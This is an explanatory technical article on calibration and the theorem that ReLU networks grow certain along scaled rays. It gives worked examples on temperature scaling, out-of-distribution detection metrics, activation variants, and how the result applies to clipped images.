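# Why ReLU networks become certain far from their training data, and what can be done about it

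## Confidence, calibration and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It might sort photographs by kind of animal, or retinal scans into healthy and diseased. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn to sort from labelled examples. The network outputs a confidence with each answer, a number between zero and one that people commonly read as the probability that the answer is right. Many of these networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers makes such a network's confidence approach one.

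Engineers had hoped to use low confidence as a signal for the system to hand a case to a person or consult another sensor. This fails when a ReLU network is certain about inputs far from its training data, and the cases that most need this help are often unlike anything in that data.

### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit. Logits can be any real numbers. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

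$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

A network that chooses between cat, dog and horse might produce logits of 2, 1 and 0 for a photograph. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts "cat", and its confidence is the largest probability, 0.67. With K classes, the confidence is at least 1/K, which is one third here. It equals this minimum, called uniform confidence, when all the logits are equal.

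Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. Multiplying the logits widens the gaps and raises the confidence, to 0.87 if 2, 1 and 0 are doubled and to 0.993 if they are multiplied by five. The calculation is the same whether or not the photograph shows an animal. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes many of the high-confidence errors that classifiers make to the softmax's fast-growing exponential.

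### Calibration and its error

A confidence of 0.67 is only useful if it means something, and the usual meaning is a frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Formally, a classifier with prediction $\hat{Y}$ and confidence $\hat{P}$ has perfect calibration if

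$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

Nobody can check this exactly on finite data, since hardly any two predictions share the same confidence. The common workaround is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Here is an invented test set of 20:

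| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.125, or 12.5%. This classifier is overconfident in every bin.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that ECE depends on the choice of bins and is unstable on small test sets. A low ECE also doesn't mean that the confidence scores are informative. A network that is right 70% of the time and assigns 0.7 confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its scores don't help the user tell which answers to distrust.

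Guo and colleagues made calibration a popular subject by finding that networks had become worse calibrated while becoming more accurate. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network of a 1990s design had an ECE of 4.85%, while a far more accurate 110-layer residual network had an ECE of 16.53%. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the predicted probabilities got worse.

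### Fitting a temperature

Guo and colleagues recommended a simple repair called temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one positive number T before the softmax. A temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps between logits and lowers the confidence. With T = 2, the animal logits become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.67 to 0.51. As T grows, the confidence tends to 1/K.

To fit T, one freezes the trained network, runs it on labelled examples held out from training, and picks the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the true class. Suppose a two-class network has a gap of 4 between its logits on each of 100 held-out images. Its confidence is then 0.98 on every image, but it is right on only 90 of them. The loss is lowest when the confidence is 0.90, which requires a gap of about 2.2, so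 the fitted T is 4/2.2, or about 1.8. On real data the gap varies from image to image but T is the same for all of them, so confidence no longer matches accuracy exactly.

Searching for T is easy. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show that the loss is a convex function of 1/T, with a single minimum provided the network misclassifies at least one held-out example. If it misclassifies none, which can happen simply because the held-out set is too small, the loss keeps falling as T goes to zero, and fitting T pushes every confidence towards one. They suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 as a safeguard.

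Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. The 110-layer network's error on CIFAR-100 stayed at 27.83% after scaling, while its ECE fell from 16.53% to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method, multiplies the logits by a fitted matrix and adds a fitted offset. On the same network, it had about ten thousand parameters to fit on 5,000 images, and it overfitted, raising the ECE to 25.49% and also increasing the error. Mattei and Loureiro prove that among all such linear adjustments, temperature scaling is the only one that always preserves the predicted class.

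### Calibration belongs to one distribution

The probability in the definition of calibration is an average over some distribution of inputs and labels. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. Inputs that this distribution never produces have no weight in the average, so setting a network's confidence on all of them to 0.2 or to 0.9999 would not change its calibration error. A digit classifier that is perfectly calibrated on digits may therefore assign any confidence to a photograph of a shoe.

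The classifier can't be calibrated on the shoe. No digit is the right answer, so the share of correct predictions is zero, but a softmax over ten classes can't output a confidence below 0.1. Assigning equal probability to all ten digits is the closest the classifier can come to abstaining.

The shoe is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one that does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. In milder cases, the classes still apply but the images look different, for example because another hospital uses another scanner. Even then, Ovadia, Nado and Dillon (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found in a large benchmark that traditional post-hoc calibration, which is applied after training, fell short. Roschewitz and colleagues later trained 420 models on eight image tasks with realistic shifts of this kind. Improving calibration on the shifted images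 often worsened it on the familiar ones. For single models, the most effective strategy was to add a small number of unrelated images, in their case photographs of textures, to the data used to fit the recalibration. Data from one distribution carry little information about how a model should behave on another, and the added images supplied some.

### Confidence as a trigger for human review

If a clinic's diagnostic network were perfectly calibrated and the clinic accepted automatic diagnoses only at confidence 0.9 or higher, at least 90% of the accepted diagnoses would be right on average, and doctors could review the rest. Guo and colleagues had this use in mind, along with a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence. But the clinic can expect 90% accuracy only for patients and scanners like those in the calibration data.

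In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) described a classifier that gives a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that it doesn't trigger human review. They argued that a system facing new kinds of input should either perform well or detect that it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask for help.

In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) tested such a referral scheme on retinal photographs from screening for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. They ran each image through the network many times with a random subset of its units switched off, and used the spread of the outputs as the measure of uncertainty. Referring the most uncertain 20% of images to a doctor raised accuracy on the rest from about 87% to at least 90%. The ordinary softmax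 output worked poorly as a substitute, and for mild disease, using it to refer up to about 30% of images did worse than choosing images at random.

Those hard cases still came from a familiar source. When the same researchers tested the network on everyday photographs unrelated to eyes, their better measure only partly distinguished them from retinal images, because the network was also uncertain about many genuine retinal images. They warned that this kind of uncertainty is not necessarily suited to finding inputs far from the training data.

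### Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a threshold

Hendrycks and Gimpel turned that task into a standard test. Their simple detector computes the confidence, accepts the input as familiar if the confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise flags it as OOD. The following example uses ten invented confidences to show how researchers score such a detector.

- Familiar inputs: 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60
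- OOD inputs: 0.98, 0.80, 0.70, 0.50, 0.40

The mean maximal confidence (MMC) is the highest class probability the network gives each input, averaged over a group of inputs. It is 0.88 for the familiar inputs and 0.68 for the out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, where a lower value is better.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random OOD one. The familiar input scores higher in 19 of the 25 possible pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.76, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

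The FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted (the "false positives") when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. With only five familiar inputs, the threshold has to accept all of them, so a single difficult familiar image lowers it to 0.60. Three of the five OOD inputs pass, giving an FPR95 of 0.60.

AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, whereas MMC measures their level, so a classifier can do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%, far too high for images that contain no digit. Real digits mostly scored even higher, so the AUROC was still 0.90. They concluded that softmax probabilities are misleading when taken alone but remain useful for ranking inputs.

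How useful confidence seems for detecting unfamiliar inputs depends on the measure. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The MMC was 0.949 on the CIFAR-10 test images and 0.800 on the house numbers. The AUROC of 0.850 looks respectable, but the FPR95 was 0.783, meaning that a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images would also have accepted about 78% of the house numbers. That makes it useless as a safety check.

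### What researchers had observed by 2018

Early evidence came from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which evolved images by repeatedly mutating them and keeping whichever scored highest for each class. Within 50 generations, this produced patterns of static that a digit classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with static, but it classified regular, repetitive patterns with a median confidence of 88%.

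Nguyen and colleagues retrained the networks with the fooling images as an extra class, with mixed results. For ImageNet, the median confidence for newly evolved images dropped to 11.7%. For digits, 15 rounds of retraining did not help, and evolution kept producing new images that were classified with 99.99% confidence. Their leading hypothesis was that a classifier divides up the whole input space, so each class gets a far larger region than its examples occupy. An image deep inside a region can then get high confidence without resembling any of the examples.

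*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that random noise can make a digit classifier confidently wrong, without any need to evolve images. The classifier was built from maxout units, which, like ReLUs, are piecewise linear. Given 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise, it assigned more than 50% probability to some digit in 98.35% of cases, and its average confidence in those cases was 92.8%. A radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points in the input space, never assigned more than 50% to any digit. The paper's explanation is close to the later theorem. Linear models give more extreme outputs far from the training data, so moving away from the data is enough to find a confident mistake, and moving further works better. The paper supported this argument with experiments but did not prove it for deep networks.

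By then, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) had also used temperature to detect OOD images, in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. They combined temperatures as high as 1,000 with a small change to each input that raises the network's confidence. For one network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against cropped ImageNet pictures, the FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. A temperature of 1,000 makes almost every output nearly uniform, so the outputs are useless as probabilities and only their order matters. Liang and colleagues also tuned their settings on 1,000 images from each OOD collection, and changing the input requires access to the network. Their success is therefore weak evidence about recalibration that uses only the network's outputs and no OOD examples.

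There were many examples of confident but meaningless predictions, and a plausible explanation for them, but no theorem establishing when they had to occur. Hein presented the proof at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2019. He told the conference magazine, CVPR Daily, that he had had the theory for a couple of years but had assumed people already knew it. He wrote it up after finding that it surprised them.

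## The theorem and its proof, premise by premise

Hein's proof takes less than a page. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many pieces and computes an affine function on each one. A straight path that continues in one direction therefore eventually stays in a single piece, where each logit changes at a constant rate. The gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others keeps widening, so the softmax probability of its class approaches 1. A network with two inputs is enough to illustrate every step and to show where steps fail.

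This network passes each of its inputs through a ReLU and uses the results as the logits of two classes:

$$f_1(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad f_2(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

At the input (2, 1) the logits are 2 and 1, so the network predicts class 1 with confidence $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.731. Multiplying the input by a scaling factor α = 10 gives logits of 20 and 10 and a confidence of 0.99995.

### Switches and regions

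A ReLU unit works like a switch that is on when its incoming sum is positive and off otherwise. Once the state of every switch is fixed, nothing nonlinear remains. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant vector, and a chain of such steps collapses into a single one. A function of this kind, a matrix times the input plus a constant, is called affine. For a network with L hidden layers, Hein and colleagues write the logits as

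$$f(x) = Vx + a, \qquad V = W^{(L+1)}\,\Sigma^{(L)}\,W^{(L)} \cdots \Sigma^{(1)}\,W^{(1)}.$$

Here $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights of layer l, and $\Sigma^{(l)}$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. V has one row per class and one column per input feature. The vector a is the combined contribution of the layers' bias terms.

V and a change only when a switch flips. The example's two switches divide the plane into four regions, the quadrants. Where both inputs are positive, V is the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Where only one input is positive, the row of the other class becomes (0, 0), and where both are negative, both rows are (0, 0). The vector a is zero in every region.

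The proof requires these regions to be convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two points of a region stays inside it. A unit in the first layer turns on or off where a weighted sum of the inputs crosses a threshold. The points where this happens form a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and the unit is on for every point on one side of it. A deeper unit's border can bend, but only where it meets an earlier unit's border. Within a region where the earlier switches are fixed, the deeper unit's incoming sum is affine in the input, so its border is flat there too. The inputs that share one setting of all N switches are therefore the intersection of N half-spaces, which is convex. N switches have at most $2^N$ settings, so the number of regions is finite.

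Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, point out that much of the literature confuses these regions with slightly different ones. Merging neighbouring regions on which the network computes the same affine function can produce a region that is not convex. For instance, ReLU(1 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)) is zero around (2, −6) and (−6, 2) but equals 1 halfway between them, at (−2, −2). The proof uses the unmerged regions, one for each setting of the switches.

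The actual number of regions is far below the limit. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on handwritten digits and counted the regions that intersect a two-dimensional slice of the input space. The count started near half the square of the number of units and changed little during training. For three layers of 20 units, that is about 1,800 regions, compared with a limit of $2^{60}$, or about a billion billion.

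### The end of a ray

By Lemma 3.1 of the paper, for every input x there is a scaling factor α such that all points βx with β ≥ α lie in the same linear region. These points are on the ray from the origin through x.

Hein and colleagues prove this by contradiction, but the same idea gives a direct proof. Once the ray leaves a region, it can't re-enter it, because the segment between the two visits would have to lie inside the region. So each region covers at most one unbroken stretch of the ray. Finitely many stretches cover the whole infinite ray, so one of them must be infinitely long, and that stretch contains every point of the ray beyond where it starts.

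In the example, every ray stays in one quadrant from the start, because both borders pass through the origin. Changing the first logit to ReLU(x₁ − 3) moves one border to x₁ = 3. The ray through (2, 1) now begins in a region where the first unit outputs zero, crosses the border at α = 1.5 and stays on the other side for all larger α.

The lemma alone does not imply high confidence. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a paper on predicting the responses of single cells, reproduces a theorem that uses the lemma to show that a model called NatPN has low confidence far from the data. In NatPN, a ReLU network maps each input to a point in a feature space, and a second component estimates the density of the data at that point. If the rows of V are linearly independent, the feature point goes to infinity along almost every ray, and the density falls to zero. NatPN uses this density as the evidence for its prediction,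 so the evidence vanishes far from the data. An ordinary classifier becomes certain there because it feeds its unbounded logits to a softmax.

### From a growing gap to certainty

Theorem 3.1 adds one condition, that in every linear region no two rows of V are equal. Then for almost every input x there is a class k whose softmax probability $p_k$ tends to one:

$$p_k(\alpha x) \to 1 \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty.$$

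For any level of confidence short of one, in other words, some finite α takes the network past it.

To prove this, take α large enough for the ray to have entered its last region. Write $v_k$ for the row of V that belongs to class k, and $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ for its dot product with x. The logit of class k at αx is then $\alpha\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, a straight line in α with slope $\langle v_k, x\rangle$. Let k* be the class with the steepest slope. Its lead over another class l is

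$$\alpha\,\langle v_{k^*} - v_l,\, x\rangle + a_{k^*} - a_l.$$

If no other class has the same slope, the first term grows without limit while the rest stays fixed. Class k* therefore eventually has the highest score, no matter how low its score starts.

Classes k and l have the same slope only if $\langle v_k - v_l, x\rangle = 0$. Because the two rows differ, the inputs that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, which has no volume. There are finitely many regions and finitely many pairs of classes, so all these hyperplanes together also have no volume. "Almost every" in the theorem means that the exceptions have no volume, so an input drawn from any continuous distribution has probability zero of landing on one of these hyperplanes.

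What remains is arithmetic. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the largest exponential shows that the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{-(\text{lead over } l)}},$$

and every term in the sum shrinks exponentially as α grows. Hein and colleagues stop at the limit, but their last line also yields a rate. Let m be the smallest difference in slope between k* and a rival, and c the largest head start $a_l - a_{k^*}$ of any rival. The confidence then falls short of one by at most $(K-1)\,e^{c - \alpha m}$, so it is at least 1 − ε once the ray is in its last region and

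$$\alpha \;\ge\; \frac{c + \ln\frac{K-1}{\varepsilon}}{m}.$$

Along the ray through (2, 1), the example has m = 1 and c = 0, so the gap between the logits is α. A confidence of 99.9% means odds of 999 to 1, which requires a gap of ln 999, or about 6.91, and so is reached at α = 6.91. At twice that distance, α = 13.8, the confidence is 99.9999%.

With the shifted border, the network predicts class 2 at first, and its confidence climbs to 0.818 at α = 1.5. Beyond the border the first logit is 2α − 3 and the second is α, so confidence in class 2 falls until the two classes are level at α = 3, with a confidence of 0.5. The network then predicts class 1, and its confidence reaches 0.999 at α = 9.91. Confidence therefore need not rise steadily along a ray, and the network can become certain of a different class from the one it predicts at the start.

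On the diagonal, the logits have equal slopes. They are equal at (1, 1) and remain equal for every α, so the confidence stays at 0.5. This exception covers only a line, but confidence rises slowly near it. From (1.01, 1), the gap between the logits grows by 0.01 per unit of α, so 99.9% confidence requires α = 691.

### When rows are equal

The quadrant where both inputs are negative is a bigger exception, covering a quarter of the plane. Both switches are off there, so the two rows of V are equal and the confidence is 0.5 at both (−2, −1) and (−2000, −1000). The example therefore violates the theorem's condition. But as Hein and colleagues note, equal rows in one region invalidate the conclusion only for points in that region, so it still holds in the other three quadrants.

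Equal rows keep the confidence from growing, but it can still be high. If the last layer adds a constant 3 to the first logit, the confidence in the dead quadrant is 0.953 at every distance.

The condition is also stricter than the proof requires, because the proof fails only when classes tie for the steepest slope. In a network with a thousand classes, two equal rows don't affect the result along a ray where a third class has a steeper slope than both.

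Hein and colleagues call the condition very weak and find it "hardly imaginable" that a normally trained network violates it, unless its output is constant. The structure of V supports this view. Each row of V is the last-layer weight vector of one class multiplied by the matrix that links the inputs to the last hidden layer. Two rows are equal only if multiplying the difference between their weight vectors by this matrix gives zero. Training leaves the weights at arbitrary real values, so this would take an exact coincidence unless the matrix itself is zero. Realistically, then, the condition fails only when a whole layer switches off, which makes the output constant.

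For random weights, Grigsby, Lindsey and Masden (2022), in *Local and global topological complexity measures of ReLU neural network functions*, worked out how often this happens. If a network has n inputs and one hidden layer of $n_1$ units, the probability that it has a region with every unit off is

$$\frac{1}{2^{n_1}} \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{n_1}{k}.$$

This probability equals one whenever the layer has no more units than there are inputs, as in the example. It is exactly one half for $n_1 = 2n + 1$ and drops quickly as more units are added. With 100 inputs and 300 units, it is below one in a hundred million. For deeper networks, the formula gives only a lower bound on the chance of a constant region, because later layers can switch off too.

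A digit classifier with 784 pixels as inputs and 500 units in its first layer would therefore be certain to have a dead region if its weights were random. Because the layer has fewer units than inputs, that region would extend to infinity, but hardly any rays would end in it. Along a given direction, each unit of a random layer ends up off with probability one half, independently of the others, so all 500 end up off in only about $2^{-500}$ of directions. A narrow layer late in the network is a more plausible cause of constant output. Grigsby and colleagues prove that for random weights and any fixed input, the chance that the input lies in a constant region is at least $2^{-w}$, where $w$ is the width of the last hidden layer. This bound is one in 1,024 for ten units, but only about $10^{-30}$ for a hundred.

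Very wide random layers are almost always safe in every direction. Xie (2026), in *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer*, studied random layers without added constants and looked for the direction with the fewest active units. Above a critical ratio of units to inputs, the probability that even this direction has at least as many active units as there are inputs tends to one as the layer grows. Xie proved that the critical ratio lies between 4 and 7, and numerical evaluation puts it near 6.7.

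Training could make dead layers more or less common than these formulas imply. Hein and colleagues provide some evidence from trained networks. In 10,000 trials for each of their image classifiers, they scaled up a random noise image, and the classifier always reached 99.9% confidence. Pixel values are never negative, though, so the trials covered only a small part of the possible directions. "Hardly imaginable" is a fair description of the chance of hitting a dead region at random, but it goes too far as a claim about whether such regions exist, because narrow networks may well have them.

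### Scaling part of the input

The condition matters more when only some of the inputs grow. A patient's record, for example, might contain one extreme laboratory value among ordinary ones. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to such cases by holding the ordinary features fixed and folding their contribution into the constants of the first layer. This leaves a smaller ReLU network whose entire input grows, so the theorem applies to it. Geometrically, the ray no longer starts at the origin, but this does not affect the proof.

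However, the smaller network must itself satisfy the equal-rows condition. Suppose x₂ stays at 1 in the example. If x₁ starts at 2 and is multiplied by a growing α, class 1 leads by 2α − 1 and the confidence tends to one. If x₁ starts at −2 instead, the first unit stays off, the logits stay at 0 and 1, and the confidence stays at 0.731. Scaling the whole input (−2, 1) would drive the confidence to one.

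Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, prove a version of the theorem for a single growing feature under stricter conditions. In the final region, every entry of V must be nonzero, and the entries in the growing feature's column must all differ. They note that these conditions fail when a decision boundary is parallel to the growing feature's axis, since moving along that axis favours neither class. In a small classifier they trained on two-dimensional toy data, V had at least one zero entry at about 6.3% of the plotted points, all in the same unbounded region.

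That figure overstates the number of exceptions to the theorem. In the quadrant where both inputs of the example are positive, half the entries of V are zero, but scaling either input alone still produces certainty. Certainty requires only that one class's score increase relative to every other class's as the feature grows.

### Leaky, smooth and saturating units

Besides plain ReLU layers, Hein and colleagues' theorem covers convolutional layers, residual layers and average pooling, all of which are linear maps. It also covers max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, because max(u, v) equals u + ReLU(v − u).

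The theorem also covers leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small number instead of zeroing them. In the example, this gives the units nonzero outputs in the dead quadrant. With a multiplier of 0.1, the logits at (−2, −1) are −0.2 and −0.1. Class 2's lead of 0.1 grows by another 0.1 with each unit of α, so its confidence reaches 99.9% at α = 69.

Certainty far from the data requires units whose output keeps changing as their input goes to infinity on at least one side. A piecewise linear activation does not guarantee this. The hard tanh, for example, leaves inputs between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips everything outside that range. Hanin and Rolnick's convexity result holds for it, so the ray lemma applies too. But along almost every ray, all the first-layer units are eventually clipped, so V is zero and the confidence stops changing.

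The GELU, a standard activation in the networks behind language models, keeps responding. It multiplies its input t by the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, which gives a smooth curve that looks like a rounded ReLU. Because this curve has no linear pieces, the proof doesn't apply as it stands, and Ulmer and Cinà left the GELU as an open question. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020), from earlier the same year, supplies most of the missing argument. It proves that the output of a ReLU network approaches an affine function along every direction. The proof uses only the activation's behaviour at plus and minus infinity, so it also holds for any continuous activation that converges to the ReLU there, as the GELU does. A GELU network's logits therefore approach straight lines along a ray, and if one class's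 logit has a larger slope than all the others, the probability of that class still tends to 1.

A single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens on the other, but a network of them can diverge on both sides if some input weights are positive and others negative. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a network of 64 GELU units to reproduce x² between −3 and 3. Of these units, 34 had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones, so each side had its own growing units, and the network diverged in both directions with slopes of 5.50 and −5.93. In a series of 15 such networks, 14 diverged on both sides. In the remaining one, all the input weights were positive and the output flattened on the left, which is the one-dimensional version of the dead quadrant.

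Tanh, which squeezes its input into the range from −1 to 1, does lead to a different outcome. Ziyin and colleagues prove that a tanh network tends to a constant along every direction. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) show that single-input networks using tanh or the similar sigmoid approach their constants exponentially fast. The table gives the confidence of the two-input example when other functions replace its ReLUs.

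| Activation | At (2, 1) | At (20, 10) | At (−2, −1) | At (−20, −10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.731 | 0.99995 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Leaky ReLU, multiplier 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.99995 | 0.525 | 0.731 |
| GELU | 0.753 | 0.99995 | 0.528 | 0.500 |
| tanh | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.500 |

The tanh row looks reassuring only because of the inputs chosen. Along the ray through (2, −1), the tanh logits tend to 1 and −1 and the confidence to 0.881. If the last layer multiplies both logits by five, the limit becomes 0.99995. Saturation therefore prevents the confidence from tending to 1, but the limit can still be just below 1. The level where a saturating network's output settles depends on its weights and may not be sensible. When Rocha and colleagues fitted x² with sigmoid units, the output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the target was only 9 at the edges of the training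 data.

Attention and layer normalisation, two standard components of language models, are not piecewise affine, so the theorem doesn't cover networks that contain them.

### Distance, training and accuracy

The bound on α depends on m and c, which come from the region the ray ends up in. The theorem doesn't limit m, c or the distance to that region, so the network could become certain just outside the training data or only a million times further away.

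Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the predictions of trained ReLU networks become nearly linear soon beyond the training range. They trained networks of various depths and widths on curved functions, then fitted straight lines to the predictions outside that range, along directions from the origin. The lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in every case.

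They also proved a rate for an idealised case, a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer, trained on squared error by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The slope of its output along any direction comes within ε of a constant at a distance proportional to 1/ε. In a classifier, the logits would therefore begin to grow apart near the edge of the data.

Xu and colleagues stress that their result doesn't follow from the finite number of regions, which only guarantees a straight line eventually. The theorem of Hein and colleagues doesn't follow from Xu and colleagues' result either. Xu and colleagues analyse one numerical output under squared error, while most classifiers have several logits and minimise the negative log-likelihood. Knowing that each logit follows a straight line also doesn't show whether one is steeper than the rest.

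According to Rocha and colleagues, Xu and colleagues describe what gradient descent converges to, whereas the argument from linear regions concerns what the architecture can represent. The architectural claim is more general, since it holds for any weights that satisfy the equal-rows condition. Training data appear nowhere in Theorem 3.1, despite the paper's title. A network with random weights becomes just as certain, and the phrase "far from the training data" applies only because a large enough α moves the input far from any finite set of examples.

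Accuracy doesn't appear in the theorem either. A straight-line continuation is often wrong. A ReLU network that has learned x² between −3 and 3 leaves that range with a slope of about 6, so at x = 6 it predicts roughly 27 when the answer is 36. But sometimes the straight line is right. Xu and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, a network with enough training data in every direction recovers a linear target everywhere. Rocha and colleagues give the example of |x|, which a ReLU network trained on an interval around zero continues almost perfectly.

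If the correct label in the two-input example is the larger input, high confidence at (20, 10) is justified. But the network would be equally confident if the labels swapped for all inputs above 5 and no training example showed the swap. Its confidence at (20, 10) depends on the distance from the origin and the slopes of its last region, so it doesn't indicate whether the pattern continues that far.

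The proof requires that α can grow without limit, but pixel values have a maximum. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that the theorem no longer yields arbitrarily high confidence on a bounded range of inputs.

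## What "far from the data" means in practice

Multiplying every pixel of a handwritten 7 by ten leaves it a 7, but puts it further from the training digits, in plain distance, than any valid photograph of a shoe can be. "Far from the training data" has at least three meanings. A scaled input is a large multiple of an ordinary one. An improbable input is one that the training distribution would rarely produce. An input can also differ in meaning, so that none of the classes fits it. These come apart easily, as four inputs to a digit classifier show:

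| Input | Scaled | Improbable | Different in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 7 with its pixel values multiplied by ten | yes | yes | no |
| A 7 in very odd handwriting | no | yes | no |
| A letter l that looks just like a 1 | no | no | yes |
| A photograph of a shoe | no | yes | yes |

The theorem of Hein and colleagues covers only scaled inputs. It doesn't say what a network does with the shoe.

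Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an input's probability density under the training distribution doesn't show whether it came from a different distribution. In their example, the training data follow a normal distribution around 0 and the out-of-distribution (OOD) data follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values 3 and −3 are equally improbable under the training distribution, but 3 is about 55 times more likely under the OOD distribution than under the training one, and −3 is about 3,000 times less likely. Density also depends on the choice of scale, so replacing a measurement with its logarithm can change which of two values is less probable.

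### Scaled noise, before and after clipping

Images can't be scaled without limit, because their pixel values usually stop at 1. In their trials with scaled-up noise, which had pixel values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, Hein and colleagues recorded the smallest α that took each image to 99.9% confidence. They then clipped the scaled images back into the valid range and checked whether the confidence was still above 95%. These are the results for ordinarily trained networks:

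| Training data | Median α for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

These distances are short, since the proof would have allowed factors in the millions, but they still lie outside the valid range of pixel values. A noise image with hundreds of pixels nearly always contains one very close to 1, so α can only reach about 1.001 before that pixel exceeds the range.

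The clipped images are valid, but the theorem doesn't explain the confidence they get, because clipping moves an image off its ray. At α = 8.1, about 88% of the values hit the maximum, so the images are mostly white with dark and coloured specks. The clipping test therefore shows that one unusual kind of valid image gets near-certain predictions. Confidence was lower on blurred noise without any scaling, where the same digit network had a mean confidence of only 0.463 and the other three networks had between 0.614 and 0.825.

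Dark training images leave more room for scaling. If a camera's training images use only the lowest tenth of the brightness range, a sunny day can multiply the pixel values by up to ten without leaving the valid range. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) gives a similar example of a network that sets a robot arm's voltages and receives brighter pixels from its camera than any in the training set.

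### Unfamiliar inputs usually lower the confidence

Most of the evidence suggests that networks are less confident on ordinary unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested real images from unrelated collections, as well as random noise, and usually found this pattern with the real images. A CIFAR-10 network averaged 72% confidence on photographs of scenes, with an AUROC of 0.95. A network trained on digits averaged 86% on handwritten characters from other alphabets, with an AUROC of 0.96. Their image networks used GELU units, which behave like ReLUs far from the origin, so an activation that levels off can't explain this result.

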